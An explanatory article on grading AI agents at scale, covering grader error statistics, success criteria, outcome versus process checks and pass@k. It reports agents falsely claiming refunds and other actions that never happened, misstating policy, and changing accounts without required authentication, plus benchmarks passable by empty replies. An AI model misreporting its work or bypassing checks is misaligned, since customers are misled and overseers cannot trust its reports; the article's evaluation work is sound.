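# Evaluating AI agents at production volume: what to measure, who grades, and how the grading is audited

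## How an agent run is recorded, graded and counted

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools. The model reads a request, calls a program or database, reads the result, and continues this way until it stops and reports to the user. Companies use agents to answer customers, change bookings, triage software incidents and prepare insurance approvals. Evaluating an agent means finding out how often its work is right, and in production the first obstacle is the volume of work. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the builders of 86 agents in pilot or full use and found that 26% of the systems served between tens of thousands and more than a million people a day. If an agent closes 100,000 cases a day and a reader needs five minutes for each, reading them all would take about a thousand people working full time. So programs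 and other language models do most of the grading, people check a small part of it, and the company makes decisions based on the percentage of work graded as correct.

The graders behind that percentage make mistakes of their own. To see where the mistakes enter, one has to take the system apart.

### What the agent reports and what it did

Most of the vocabulary here follows Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide of January 2026. A task is a single piece of work with defined inputs and success criteria. A run is one attempt at a task (Anthropic calls it a "trial"). The same agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next because a model's output varies. The transcript is the full record of the run: messages, tool calls, tool results, and the model's reasoning where the software keeps it. The outcome is the actual state of the world after the run. A grader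 is any program, model or person that scores some part of the transcript or the outcome. The agent under evaluation, or producer, includes the prompts, tools and surrounding software as well as the model, so a new prompt makes a new producer even if the model stays the same.

Anthropic illustrates the difference between transcript and outcome with a flight booking. The transcript may end with the agent telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

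*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analyzes 9,876 public runs of customer-service agents from eight model families. The runs came from a benchmark that compares the final state of the environment with the correct one, and 1,730 of them failed. In 45–48% of the failures on airline and retail tasks, the agent ended by claiming an action that had not happened. One airline agent reported a $686 refund to the customer's card, but the database had no record of it. The share was only 3% on telecom tasks, possibly because the simulated customer could check the state independently. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because the benchmark has only one such domain. The shares are approximate because a pattern-matching program classified the closing messages, and it agreed with a human reader on 91.5% of a sample of 200.

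This matters for grading because many model graders work from the transcript alone. Advani also asked five language models to tell the false successes from the real ones, using several different prompts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, no combination of model and prompt scored above 0.65, even when the prompt included the benchmark's specification of the task. Confident closing language made the models more likely to answer "completed", regardless of what had happened. The five models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones may well do better, but any grader without access to the database can only infer the outcome.

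Terms vary between suppliers, and the differences can change the count. Google Cloud's *Run offline evaluations* distinguishes a trace, the record of a single execution path, from a session, the whole conversation between user and agent. A customer who comes back twice with further questions may produce one session and several traces. If two of three traces pass, the success rate for that customer is 67% when counted by trace and either 0% or 100% when counted by session. In the refund example below, one case is one run.

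### One refund through the pipeline

Suppose a customer writes that a parcel arrived damaged and asks for a refund. The agent verifies the customer's identity, looks up the order and the refund policy, issues the refund and sends a confirmation.

A grader can only use what the software recorded, and the default settings may record little. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of an open standard for logging what software does, has fields for the agent's version, the conversation's identifier, the model and the number of tokens used. The fields for message text and system instructions are opt-in. A company that accepts the defaults can therefore know that a run took place and how many tokens it used, but not what the agent wrote. Google Cloud's *Continuous evaluation with online monitors*, the manual for a commercial live-grading service, requires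 developers to export prompts, responses, system instructions and tool definitions before scoring can start. The payment ledger is not part of the transcript, so someone has to link the two before a grader can check the outcome.

The grader's work needs a record too, because without one nobody can later reconstruct why a given refund passed. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping the grading model's logs alongside those of the model that did the task, together with model versions, prompt templates and scoring settings. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments' AI institutes.

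Code checks usually come next, because they cost little and can run on every case. Anthropic's guide sketches a set for a refund task. A program confirms that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed, that the agent called the identity check, that the amount was at most 100, that a confirmation went out, and that the conversation took no more than ten turns. A model grader then scores what the program can't: whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly, and based its answer on the policy it had looked up. (The choice between code, models and people is a subject in itself.)

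People then review some of the runs. In every case study by Pan and colleagues where a team used a model grader, the team paired it with human review. The grader gave each verdict a confidence score, and experts reviewed the low-confidence verdicts and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. The random sample gives the team a chance to catch errors in high-confidence verdicts.

Human readers also find faults in the grading. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing research results. A researcher at Anthropic discovered that the grader was rejecting "96.12" because the answer key had "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that nobody could reproduce certain tasks exactly. The same model scored 95% after the bugs were fixed and it was run with a less restrictive software wrapper.

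The verdicts then become a pass rate, which is the number of passes divided by the number of graded runs. This rate depends on which runs are graded. Google Cloud's service runs about every ten minutes, scores a sample of recent traces and writes the results to a dashboard. The operator sets the sampling percentage and a cap on the number of samples, and can restrict the monitor to traces that match a filter, such as those above a certain duration. The number on the dashboard therefore describes only the traces selected by those settings. Excluding tasks has a similar effect. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), on an exercise in testing agents, reports a "discrepancy rate", the share of tasks on which a human and a model grader reached different pass/fail verdicts. The calculation leaves out tasks that the human marked as not assessable, which is reasonable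 because the model grader didn't have that option. But people often found these tasks hard as well, so the rate describes an easier set of tasks.

Finally, a person or program decides whether to reopen the case, hold back a new version or leave things alone. The grader's output may not be connected to this decision. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studies a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders for brands in South-East Asia. Its built-in model grader noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 test conversations. The release gate failed none of the 220, because the developers had connected it to crashes, missing responses and a few hard-coded assertions, but not to anything the grader wrote. A test program generated these conversations, so the 125 is weak evidence of how often real customers met a defect. The missing connection doesn't depend on the traffic, though, and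 a team could find the same fault by feeding one known bad run through its own pipeline and checking whether it triggers any action.

### Tests before release and live traffic

Before release, a team writes the tasks itself. In a task about a damaged parcel, for example, the team decides what the customer paid and which policy applies, so it knows the right final state in advance. Anthropic recommends also preparing a reference solution for every task, a known working output that passes all the graders. This proves that the task is solvable and that the graders accept a correct answer. The team can also repeat a task from a clean starting point any number of times and compare two versions of the agent on identical work. However, it can't know whether the invented customers resemble the real ones.

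Requests in live traffic are real, but nobody has written correct answers to grade them against. According to Anthropic's comparison of methods, production monitoring shows how agents actually perform but "lacks ground truth for grading". In the refund case, a program can check on live traffic whether the money left the account, so the false refund that Advani describes can be detected the same day. But no program can look up whether the parcel was really damaged, or whether a sensible employee would have made an exception to the policy, so the live system has only a grader's opinion on those questions.

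Sometimes a team learns only later whether a run was correct. Pan and colleagues interviewed one team that runs an AI agent for insurance and learns of its errors through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. Complaints arrive sooner, but few customers complain, and those who do tend to have severe problems.

Many teams evaluate their agents only in live use. Of Pan and colleagues' 20 case studies, 75% had no benchmark set and relied on comparisons between live versions, user feedback and monitoring. Among the 31 survey respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% used human checks, 52% model graders and 42% rules. Both samples are small, date from 2025 and came largely from the researchers' own networks, and the mix of methods has probably changed since. Even so, model grading of live work seems to have developed where teams had no answer key to test the grader against.

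### A day of 100,000 refunds

This fictional example assumes that the true outcomes are known. A refund agent handles 100,000 cases a day and succeeds in 90% of them. A model grader reads every run and marks it pass or fail.

The grader's sensitivity is the share of truly good runs that it passes, here 0.95. Its specificity is the share of truly failed runs that it rejects, here 0.70. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, write these as q1 and q0. Throughout, a "positive" is a run that the grader passes. Some papers use it to mean a defect or violation, which swaps sensitivity and specificity.

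| | Grader passes | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly good | 85,500 | 4,500 | 90,000 |
| Truly failed | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 88,500 | 11,500 | 100,000 |

The dashboard shows 88.5%, against a true rate of 90%. That looks like a small error, but the grader got 7,500 cases wrong. Its 4,500 wrongful rejections and 3,000 wrongful passes pull the rate in opposite directions and mostly cancel. (If a team knows the sensitivity and specificity, it can correct the 88.5%.)

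Normally the company sees only the bottom row. To fill in the rest, it needs reference labels, which are verdicts it is prepared to treat as true, usually from people who have discussed their disagreements. Runs that have both a reference label and a grader's verdict form a calibration set, which the company uses to calculate the grader's sensitivity and specificity.

Of the 11,500 rejected runs, 7,000 (61%) are real failures, so an employee who reviews the rejections will find nothing wrong with about four in ten. Another 3,000 failures are among the passed runs, where they make up 3.4% of the total. Reviewers who check only rejections will never see them.

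Those column figures depend on the agent as much as on the grader. Suppose the agent improves until 99% of its runs are good, while the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The grader now rejects 4,950 good runs and 700 failed ones, so only 12% of its rejections are actual failures. That share is low because there are fewer failures to find, but the reviewers will conclude that the grader has got worse.

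### Why raw agreement misleads

Most people first calculate raw agreement, the share of runs on which the grader's verdict matches the truth. Here it is (85,500 + 7,000) / 100,000, or 92.5%.

A program that passes every run would grade all 90,000 good runs correctly and all the failed ones incorrectly, for 90% agreement with the truth. That is 2.5 points below the real grader, even though the program catches no failures. Lee and colleagues use the same extreme case to show that such a grader gives a success rate of 100% whatever the agent does. With the improved agent, the program agrees with the truth more often than the real grader does, 99% of the time compared with 94.75%.

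The problem shows up with real graders too. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two model graders at Meta on 1,000 labelled examples, of which 8.3% violated a policy. Grader A passed 85% of the acceptable examples and rejected 76% of the violations, while grader B passed 92% and rejected 57%. B has the higher raw agreement, 90% to 85%, although it missed 43% of the violations. A grader that never flagged anything would have scored 91.7%, higher than either.

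Collot and colleagues recommend Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, or its rescaled equivalent, balanced accuracy:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

For the refund grader, J is 0.95 + 0.70 − 1 = 0.65. The program that passes everything gets 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and a grader that flips a coin also gets 0. In the Meta comparison, A gets 0.61 and B gets 0.49. J is also the fraction of a real change in the success rate that shows up in the reported rate. If the refund agent's true success rate falls by 10 points, from 90% to 80%, the reported rate falls by 6.5 points, from 88.5% to 82%.

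Sensitivity is a share of the good runs and specificity is a share of the failed runs, so a change in the ratio of good to failed runs alone doesn't change J. J can still change if the kinds of failures change, for example if the easy ones disappear and only subtle ones remain. J also gives both error rates equal weight, so a company that loses far more on an undetected wrong refund than on an unnecessary review should look at sensitivity and specificity separately.

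Cohen's kappa takes a different route. It asks how far agreement exceeds what two graders would reach by chance, given how often each of them passes a run:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the refund example, 90% of runs are truly good and the grader passes 88.5%. If the grader's verdicts were unrelated to the true outcomes, a run would be both good and passed with probability 0.90 × 0.885 = 0.7965, and both bad and failed with probability 0.10 × 0.115 = 0.0115. Chance agreement is therefore 0.808. Observed agreement is 0.925, so kappa is (0.925 − 0.808) / (1 − 0.808) = 0.61. A grader that passed every run would again have a kappa of 0.

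Kappa exposes the do-nothing grader, but unlike J it depends on the mix of good and bad runs. When the agent improves, the same grader's kappa drops from 0.61 to 0.20. Collot and colleagues object to kappa for this reason, and because it measures how consistent two raters are, whereas choosing a grader requires measuring its accuracy against the truth. That seems right for graders, but kappa remains useful for measuring consistency between two people who label the same runs when neither person's labels are the truth. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators independently read 80 of the ordering agent's conversations. They agreed on 72, or 90%. One had flagged 15 conversations as defective and the other 9, with 8 in common. Since most conversations were fine, chance alone would have produced 74% agreement. Kappa was 0.61, with an interval from 0.33 to 0.83 because the sample was so small.

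*Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a model grader's verdicts on legal answers with those of human annotators. Both accepted 61.2% of the answers and both rejected 27.1%. The grader rejected another 10.8% that the annotators accepted, and accepted the remaining 0.9%, which the annotators rejected. The paper's other statistics for this grader can be calculated from these four figures.

| Grader | Truly good | Raw agreement | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Kappa |
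|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund grader | 90% | 92.5% | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Passes everything | 90% | 90% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Refund grader, improved agent | 99% | 94.75% | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| *Beyond Case Law* | 72% | 88.3% | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

The legal grader has the lowest raw agreement of the four but is the best at separating good answers from bad. Its mistakes are mostly rejections of correct but underspecified answers, which take up reviewers' time. It passes almost no wrong answers, whereas the refund grader passes three in ten failures.

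Published agreement figures rarely come with enough detail to make this comparison. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of model graders in medicine, found 13 studies with raw agreement between 0.66 and 0.96 (median 0.83). Without the share of good answers in each study, we can't tell which graders beat the program that passes everything. Agreement also depends on the reference used. In one of the studies, the same verdicts from a grader matched at least one expert 83% of the time and the majority of the experts 51% of the time.

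## Deciding what counts as a good run

The refund agent's 90% success rate depends on a definition of success. A company usually starts with an aim, such as resolving refund requests fairly and quickly, but two employees who read the same run may disagree about whether the agent achieved it. Anthropic suggests that a task is clear enough if two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict. "The agent treated the customer fairly" will often fail this standard. "The refund equals the price paid for the damaged item, less any earlier refund on it" should pass, because both experts would look up the same figures.

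### Writing the criteria

Practitioners disagree about when to write criteria. Anthropic recommends building evaluations before the agent can pass them, partly because this makes a team settle how the agent should handle edge cases. In *AI Evals*, a collection of answers to their students' questions, Husain and Shankar (2026) generally advise against this because a team can't predict how a language model will fail. They want an expert to first read at least 30 runs, write free-form notes on anything that looks wrong, and then group the notes into recurring failures. In one of their examples, a support agent passes refunds to a human because the policy requires it, and the team may realize how much this frustrates customers only after reading a few conversations.

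Husain and Shankar make an exception for constraints where the team knows exactly what success looks like, and a refund policy contains many of those. So a company could take its rules on money and identity from the policy before launch, and write criteria for the quality of the conversation after reading some runs. For the refund agent, the result might be:

| Kind | Criterion | Role |
|---|---|---|
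| Outcome | The ledger shows one refund of the amount the policy allows, or none if the policy forbids it | Must hold |
| Process | An identity check succeeded before any refund | Must hold |
| Process | The agent checked that the order was eligible before any refund | Must hold |
| Side effects | Nothing else changed in the customer's account | Must hold |
| Truth of the reply | Every amount, date, action and rule in the reply matches the records and the policy | Must hold |
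| Conversation | The agent answered each question and explained its decision | Partial credit |
| Cost and time | Turns, seconds and tokens used | Recorded |

The outcome criterion has to cover correct refusals and should accept every valid result, including a replacement parcel if the policy offers one. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends this for any check on a final state, and also recommends checking the parts of the state that the agent should have left alone. A program that checks only the damaged order would pass an agent that refunded it correctly and then cancelled the customer's next delivery.

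A criterion can also go wrong by testing for a sign of the outcome instead of the outcome. Zhu and colleagues found this flaw in CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can attack web applications. The benchmark counted one type of attack as successful whenever a certain command appeared in the database log, even if the database had never executed it, which inflated measured success by 32.5 percentage points. A refund check would have the same flaw if it counted a ledger entry marked "requested" as proof of payment.

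The accuracy of the agent's reply needs its own criterion because a correct ledger doesn't guarantee it. An agent may refund the right amount and then tell the customer the money will arrive tomorrow, when the payment system showed ten days.

Cost and time vary a lot between agents with similar outcomes. In tests for Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, a 2026 set of customer-service tasks, some models took nine times as long as others to reach similar accuracy. Cost and time are worth recording for every run, but a refund that took eleven turns can still be correct. A hard limit makes sense only if a late result has no value.

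### Combining the criteria

A run passes only if it meets all five must-hold criteria. Husain and Shankar call the share of runs that pass the "pass all" rate and recommend showing the rate for each criterion beneath it. If the agent meets each criterion in 98% of runs and the failures are independent, about 90% of runs pass (0.98⁵). If the failures all fall on the same runs, 98% pass. With twenty independent criteria at 98% each, only 67% would pass, although the agent is no worse at any of them. A long list therefore makes the pass rate hard to interpret, and a company should probably include only criteria whose failure would make it reopen the case.

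The alternative is a weighted average with a pass mark, which Anthropic lists as one option. However, good marks can then make up for a serious failure. If the five criteria count equally, a run that pays a refund without an identity check but does everything else correctly scores 80 out of 100. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes a compromise. The paper's tool, AgentPex, gives each run either the weighted average of all its scores or its lowest score on any critical criterion, whichever is lower. If identity checks were marked as critical, the same run would score 0.

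Anthropic also argues for partial credit. In its example, a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. That distinction helps an engineer compare two versions of an agent, but the customer gets no refund in either case. Partial credit therefore works better as a separate measure of progress than as part of the success rate.

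Husain and Shankar prefer pass/fail criteria to scores from 1 to 5 because annotators disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, and often choose a middle value to avoid a hard decision. Scales also need larger samples to show a real change. To track gradual improvement, Husain and Shankar would split a quality into several pass/fail checks, such as whether the reply contains each of five expected facts. This works well for completeness but loses information about severity, since a refund that is $1 too high and one that is $1,000 too high both fail. For money, at least, the company can record the size of the error next to the verdict.

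### Grading the result or the path

The two process criteria in the table are controversial. Anthropic advises that it is often better to grade what the agent produced than the path it took. A test that requires particular tool calls in a fixed order will fail agents that find valid approaches its designers hadn't thought of. Anthropic mentions a flight-booking task on which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The run failed the test as written but gave the user a better solution.

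That example is less clear than it looks. The task came from τ²-bench, which compares the final database and the agent's messages with an answer key, so the problem was probably an incomplete list of acceptable results rather than a required sequence of steps. An airline might also prefer an agent that doesn't use loopholes.

Much of the evidence for the other side comes from the original τ-bench, which Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released in June 2024. A language model plays the customer of an airline or an online shop. The agent has tools and a written policy. A program then compares the final database with the expected one.

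Zhu and colleagues showed that this check could reward doing nothing. In 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the correct final state is an unchanged database. An agent that returned empty replies passed all of these, so it scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent running on GPT-4o scored 35%. A few other tasks were graded only by searching the reply for certain text, so an agent could pass them by printing the whole database. Sierra has since corrected many tasks after outside audits, though its newer banking tasks still measure success by database updates. Fixing these faults doesn't require grading the steps the agent took. For example, requiring the agent to explain its refusal would fail the empty replies.

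Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) make a broader criticism in *Beyond Task Completion*. They ran three models on τ-bench, four times per task, and had GPT-5 read each transcript alongside the policy and the expected answer. They counted a success only if the run also met six criteria: the agent had to act within the policy, describe the policy accurately, report data accurately, report its own actions accurately, respect the customer's stated wishes and answer every direct question.

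| Model | Tasks | Success rate | Success rate with all six criteria | Successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

On retail tasks, Mistral scores higher than Kimi by the original measure but lower by the stricter one, so the choice of measure would change which of the two a company buys. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that GPT-5 had flagged and agreed with about 94–95% of the flags, depending on the model. Few of the flags were therefore false alarms, but GPT-5 may still have missed other violations.

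Most of the violations in the paper were false statements, although its title and the term "corrupt success" suggest agents that break rules to get results. In the airline cases, untrue claims about the policy, the data or the agent's own actions made up 54% of GPT-5's violations, 67% of Kimi's and 69% of Mistral's. Actions that broke the policy made up 35%, 30% and 24%. Since a reply to a customer is something the agent produced, a company could follow Anthropic's advice exactly and still mark a run as failed because of a false reply. The dispute about the path concerns only the actions that broke the policy, about a quarter to a third of the violations.

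Sharma and colleagues report a higher rate of violations, but many of them are trivial. Their tool, AgentPex, uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and then checks transcripts against them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 58 runs with a perfect score on τ²-bench, and 48 of those (83%) broke at least one procedural rule. AgentPex found 723 violations across all 140 of the model's runs, and in 449 of them the model broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message.

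The number of rules alone makes a high violation rate likely. In the airline case that Sharma and colleagues describe, AgentPex extracted 68 rules on output and 36 on the order of actions. An agent that obeyed each of these 104 rules 99% of the time, independently, would complete only about 35% of its runs without a violation. AgentPex also marked the agent down for not looking up the reservations again after cancelling them. That step came from a plan that a language model had predicted for the task, much like the fixed sequence of steps that Anthropic warns against.

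### Scoring progress step by step

An agent's path can be worth grading even if it breaks no rules. OSWorld is a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer and programs inspect the resulting files. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) objects that such a check gives the same zero to an agent that fails at the first stage and one that fails at the ninth. It also can't show which actions went wrong or how much effort the agent wasted.

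Their benchmark has 305 tasks divided into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task. They kept only tasks in which each subgoal depends on earlier ones, so the work itself determines the order, not a designer's preference. Annotators labeled each step of the recorded runs with the subgoal it was aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. Wang and colleagues used the resulting 67,264 labels to test model graders and chose GPT-5.6 Sol to score new runs. It matched the human labels for subgoal completion 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for a second person. It was much weaker at judging whether a single step had made progress.

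The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed every feasible subgoal in 77.7% of tasks. Claude Opus 5 did so in 75.7% and scored 83.4% on OSWorld, but the two benchmarks contain different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure how much end-state checks miss. The details of the runs are better evidence. Opus 5 completed all the subgoals of one task but spent 59 consecutive steps on irrelevant actions. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 9.9 steps per completed subgoal, about twice as many as GPT-5.6 Sol.

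Partial credit also changes the ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol completed more of the feasible subgoals than Opus 4.8 (93.1% to 86.7%), but Opus 4.8 finished more whole tasks (77.7% to 74.8%). An employer who can finish incomplete work by hand might prefer Sol, while one who needs finished work might prefer Opus.

Wang and colleagues also argue that capable agents may reach the right final state by unacceptable means. The concern is fair, but their labels record whether a step made progress, not whether the agent was allowed to take it. OSWorld-Pro therefore supports measuring efficiency and partial progress, but offers little evidence about rule-breaking.

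### A few fixed rules and a free order

One way to settle the dispute is to enforce a few rules that the agent must never break and leave the rest of the path open. *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that works this way, with 663 tasks in banking, healthcare and three other domains. A run passes if the final database is right, the agent took no forbidden action, and every action that serves the customer came after the checks it requires. Rules can be combined with "and", "or" or "then", and only "then" fixes the order. To book a driving test, for example, the agent must confirm that the customer is at least 16 and has passed the knowledge test, in either order. To confirm someone's identity, it can use a password or a social security number.

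Code does all the checking, so the approach is practical where the rules are precise. It also clearly separated early 2025 models, with GPT-4o passing 69% of the tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49%.

*AgentRx* (2026), on diagnosing failed runs, offers a convenient format for such rules. Each has a guard, which determines when the rule applies, and an assertion, which must then be true. For the refund agent:

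- Guard: the agent issues a refund. Assertion: an identity check for the owner of the order succeeded earlier in the run.
- Guard: the agent issues a refund. Assertion: the agent checked earlier in the run that this order was eligible.

The agent can make the two checks in either order, ask questions in between, or use a tool that does both. If the customer only asks about the policy, neither rule applies. *Prefix Executability* (2026) applies the same principle to every tool call. Its scorer tests whether each call was possible in the current state rather than comparing the run with a single reference path, because many tasks allow several valid orders.

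A run should fail if the agent skipped the eligibility check, even if the customer turned out to be eligible, because the company can't always tell whether the outcome was right. On a test task with a known answer, it can see that the result was right and the agent was lucky. Live traffic has no known answer to check against, and a refund to an impostor can look the same in the ledger as a refund to the customer. The missing identity check may be the only visible sign of the error. This suggests putting a rule on the list if breaking it can cause harm that the outcome check wouldn't detect.

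Most of the violations found by Sharma and colleagues are easy to sort by that standard. Writing a message and calling a tool at the same time harms nobody. In 11 cases Claude did arithmetic in its reply without using the required calculator, but a program that compares the refund with the correct amount would catch any mistake that affected the payment. But in 7 cases OpenAI's o4-mini changed customers' accounts without the required authentication, and those runs should fail whatever the final state. Sharma and colleagues call for separating mandatory rules from advice. They don't report how many of the 48 runs would still fail under a short list of mandatory rules, so it is unclear how much outcome grading misses once the trivial rules are removed.

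The compromise needs a written policy, so it can't cover norms that experienced staff follow but nobody has written down. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their own criteria have this limit. The compromise also won't settle cases like the airline loophole, where the company first has to decide what it wants.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures describe how an agent's results vary between attempts at the same task. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others:

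pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If an agent succeeds on 75% of attempts, the chance that it succeeds on all three of three attempts (pass^3) is 0.75³, or 42%, and the chance that it succeeds on at least one (pass@3) is 1 − 0.25³, or 98%. The same agent can therefore look unreliable or nearly perfect, depending on which measure its maker reports.

These formulas apply to a single task. For a set of tasks, a team has to calculate each measure task by task and then average the results, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half of its tasks and succeeds half the time on the others. Its average is still 75%, but pass^3 is (1 + 0.125) / 2, or 56%, and pass@3 is 94%. Cao and colleagues' results show the same effect. GPT-5's 79% success rate on retail tasks would imply a pass^4 of 39% if all the tasks were equally hard, but the measured figure was 58%. With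 the six extra criteria, GPT-5 completed 87% of the tasks properly at least once in four attempts (pass@4), but only 24% all four times (pass^4).

Pass@k is relevant if someone can recognize a good attempt and discard the others without harm, as when a programmer runs tests on several versions of a program. A refund agent's mistakes can't be discarded this way, because a wrong payment has already left the account. Each request gets one attempt, so the ordinary success rate measures the share of a day's requests that the agent handles correctly. Pass^k measures the chance that the agent correctly handles all k requests from a returning customer. At 90% per run, that chance is 59% for five equally difficult requests.

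### What customers' reactions add

Complaints, escalations and reversals come from outside the grading system, so they can reveal failures that no criterion covers. An escalation is a case that the agent or the customer passes to an employee. A reversal is a later decision to undo what the agent did, such as paying a refund it refused. Reversals are usually the most informative, because an employee has looked at the facts again and reached a different conclusion.

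Escalations are harder to interpret. Some are correct because the policy reserves certain cases for people. An agent can also lower its escalation rate by refusing to hand over cases that need a person. Husain and Shankar recommend following the case until the customer's need is resolved, and recording why the handover happened, how long the customer waited and whether the employee received enough information. A criterion for escalation should therefore test whether the case needed a person, and the company should track the overall rate separately.

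A complaint rate is a poor substitute for an error rate. Suppose an agent handles 100,000 cases in a day and fails on 10,000 of them. Suppose also that one in twenty customers complains after a failed run and one in a hundred complains after a good run, perhaps because the agent rightly refused a refund. The company would receive 500 complaints about failures and 900 about good runs. Nearly two-thirds of the complaints would concern correct work, and 9,500 failures would produce no complaint.

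The silent failures also differ from the reported ones. Some customers accept a wrongful refusal because they don't know the policy or don't have time to argue. Others believe a false confirmation and never check their bank statement. Customers who receive too much money have little reason to report it, so a company that relies on complaints will hear about underpayments far more often than overpayments.

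## Choosing graders: code, models and people

Each of the refund agent's criteria needs a grader, which can be a program, a language model that reads the transcript, a language model that can also query the systems the agent used, or a person. Anthropic recommends programs where possible, models where programs fall short, and people sparingly, to validate the other graders. Cost is one reason for that order, but the first thing to establish about any grader is what information it can access.

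| Criterion | Grader | Evidence it needs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refund or refusal | Program for the amount, model or person for the damage | Ledger, order, policy, customer's photos | The amount is right but the parcel was never damaged |
| Identity check before any refund | Program | Tool-call log | An impostor knows the password |
| Eligibility check before any refund | Program | Tool-call log | The agent checks and then ignores the result |
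| No other changes to the account | Program | Account before and after the run | An employee's change looks like the agent's |
| Reply matches records and policy | Program for simple amounts, model for the rest | Transcript, ledger, policy | The model overlooks a subtle misstatement |
| Questions answered, decision explained | Model, with people checking | Transcript | Customers find the explanation less clear than the grader does |
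| Turns, seconds and tokens | Program | Run log | Very little |

The first criterion needs more than one grader. A program can calculate that a $40 refund is due on a damaged $40 item, but it can't determine whether the item was damaged. A model can compare the customer's description and photos with the order, and a person may have to decide the doubtful cases.

### Programs

A grading program costs almost nothing per run and always gives the same run the same verdict. Most of the expense is in writing the rules and updating them when the policy or the tools change. A mistake in a rule affects every run the rule covers. A common mistake is rejecting a valid result that the rule's author didn't expect.

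*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) includes figures from which we can calculate how often this happens. Its benchmark, MobileJudgeBench, contains runs by agents that operate Android phones, which people labeled as successful or failed. For 205 of the runs, a program also checked the phone's final state. It passed 68 of the 78 runs that people labeled successful and 1 of the 127 that they labeled failed, so its sensitivity was 0.87 and its specificity 0.99. The people worked from screenshots and action logs, so the program may have been right in some of the 11 disagreements.

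### Models that read the transcript

A model grader can assess text that no one has written a rule for, such as the explanation of a refusal. It costs more than a program, and its verdicts on the same run can vary. When Wang, Gu and colleagues graded the same 100 runs three times, the verdict changed on 6 of them with GPT-5-mini and on 4 with Gemini 3 Flash.

A model grader also can't check anything the transcript leaves out. The grader prompt in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) partly addresses this by requiring the model to flag any real-world action that the agent claimed without a matching successful tool call earlier in the conversation. That should catch an agent that reports a refund it never attempted, but it won't catch a refund for which the payment tool returned "success" without moving any money.

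The same prompt instructs the model to judge the agent only on information the agent could see. This is a fair way to assess conduct. If the payment tool reported success when the payment had failed, the agent did nothing wrong by believing it, but the customer still has no money. A program connected to the ledger should therefore check the outcome, even if a model has already passed the run.

### Writing the grader's prompt

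A grading prompt can fail because it has no category for important faults. In the food-ordering system that Zhang and colleagues studied, the model grader scored intent, brand voice and personalization. In 114 conversations, its free-text notes described a problem with the cart or with the customer's confirmation of the order, but in 113 of these it marked the fault under brand voice. Anyone reading only the scores would have concluded that the agent's tone was the problem. Over several batches, human reviewers found 30 recurring problems, half of them in categories the grader could not record.

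Once the criteria are right, Anthropic advises grading each one in a separate call. This probably keeps a curt reply from affecting the verdict on whether the amount was right. Anthropic reports no measurements, though, and the contact-center grader in *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026) returns seven verdicts and ratings together. Separate calls also multiply the cost, so a team should test both approaches on its own labeled runs.

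Each condition should describe something the grader can point to in the record, such as "Every refund the agent reports has a successful refund call earlier in the run."

The grader also needs the facts of each case. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) supplies these as grading notes, short statements of what must be true for one task, such as "Agent should cancel reservation K1NW8N." GPT-4.1 checks each note in its own call, repeated several times, and the majority verdict counts. It is prompted to ignore style, to give its reasons before its grade, and to mark a note as incomplete if the agent only thought about a necessary tool call or falsely implied having made it.

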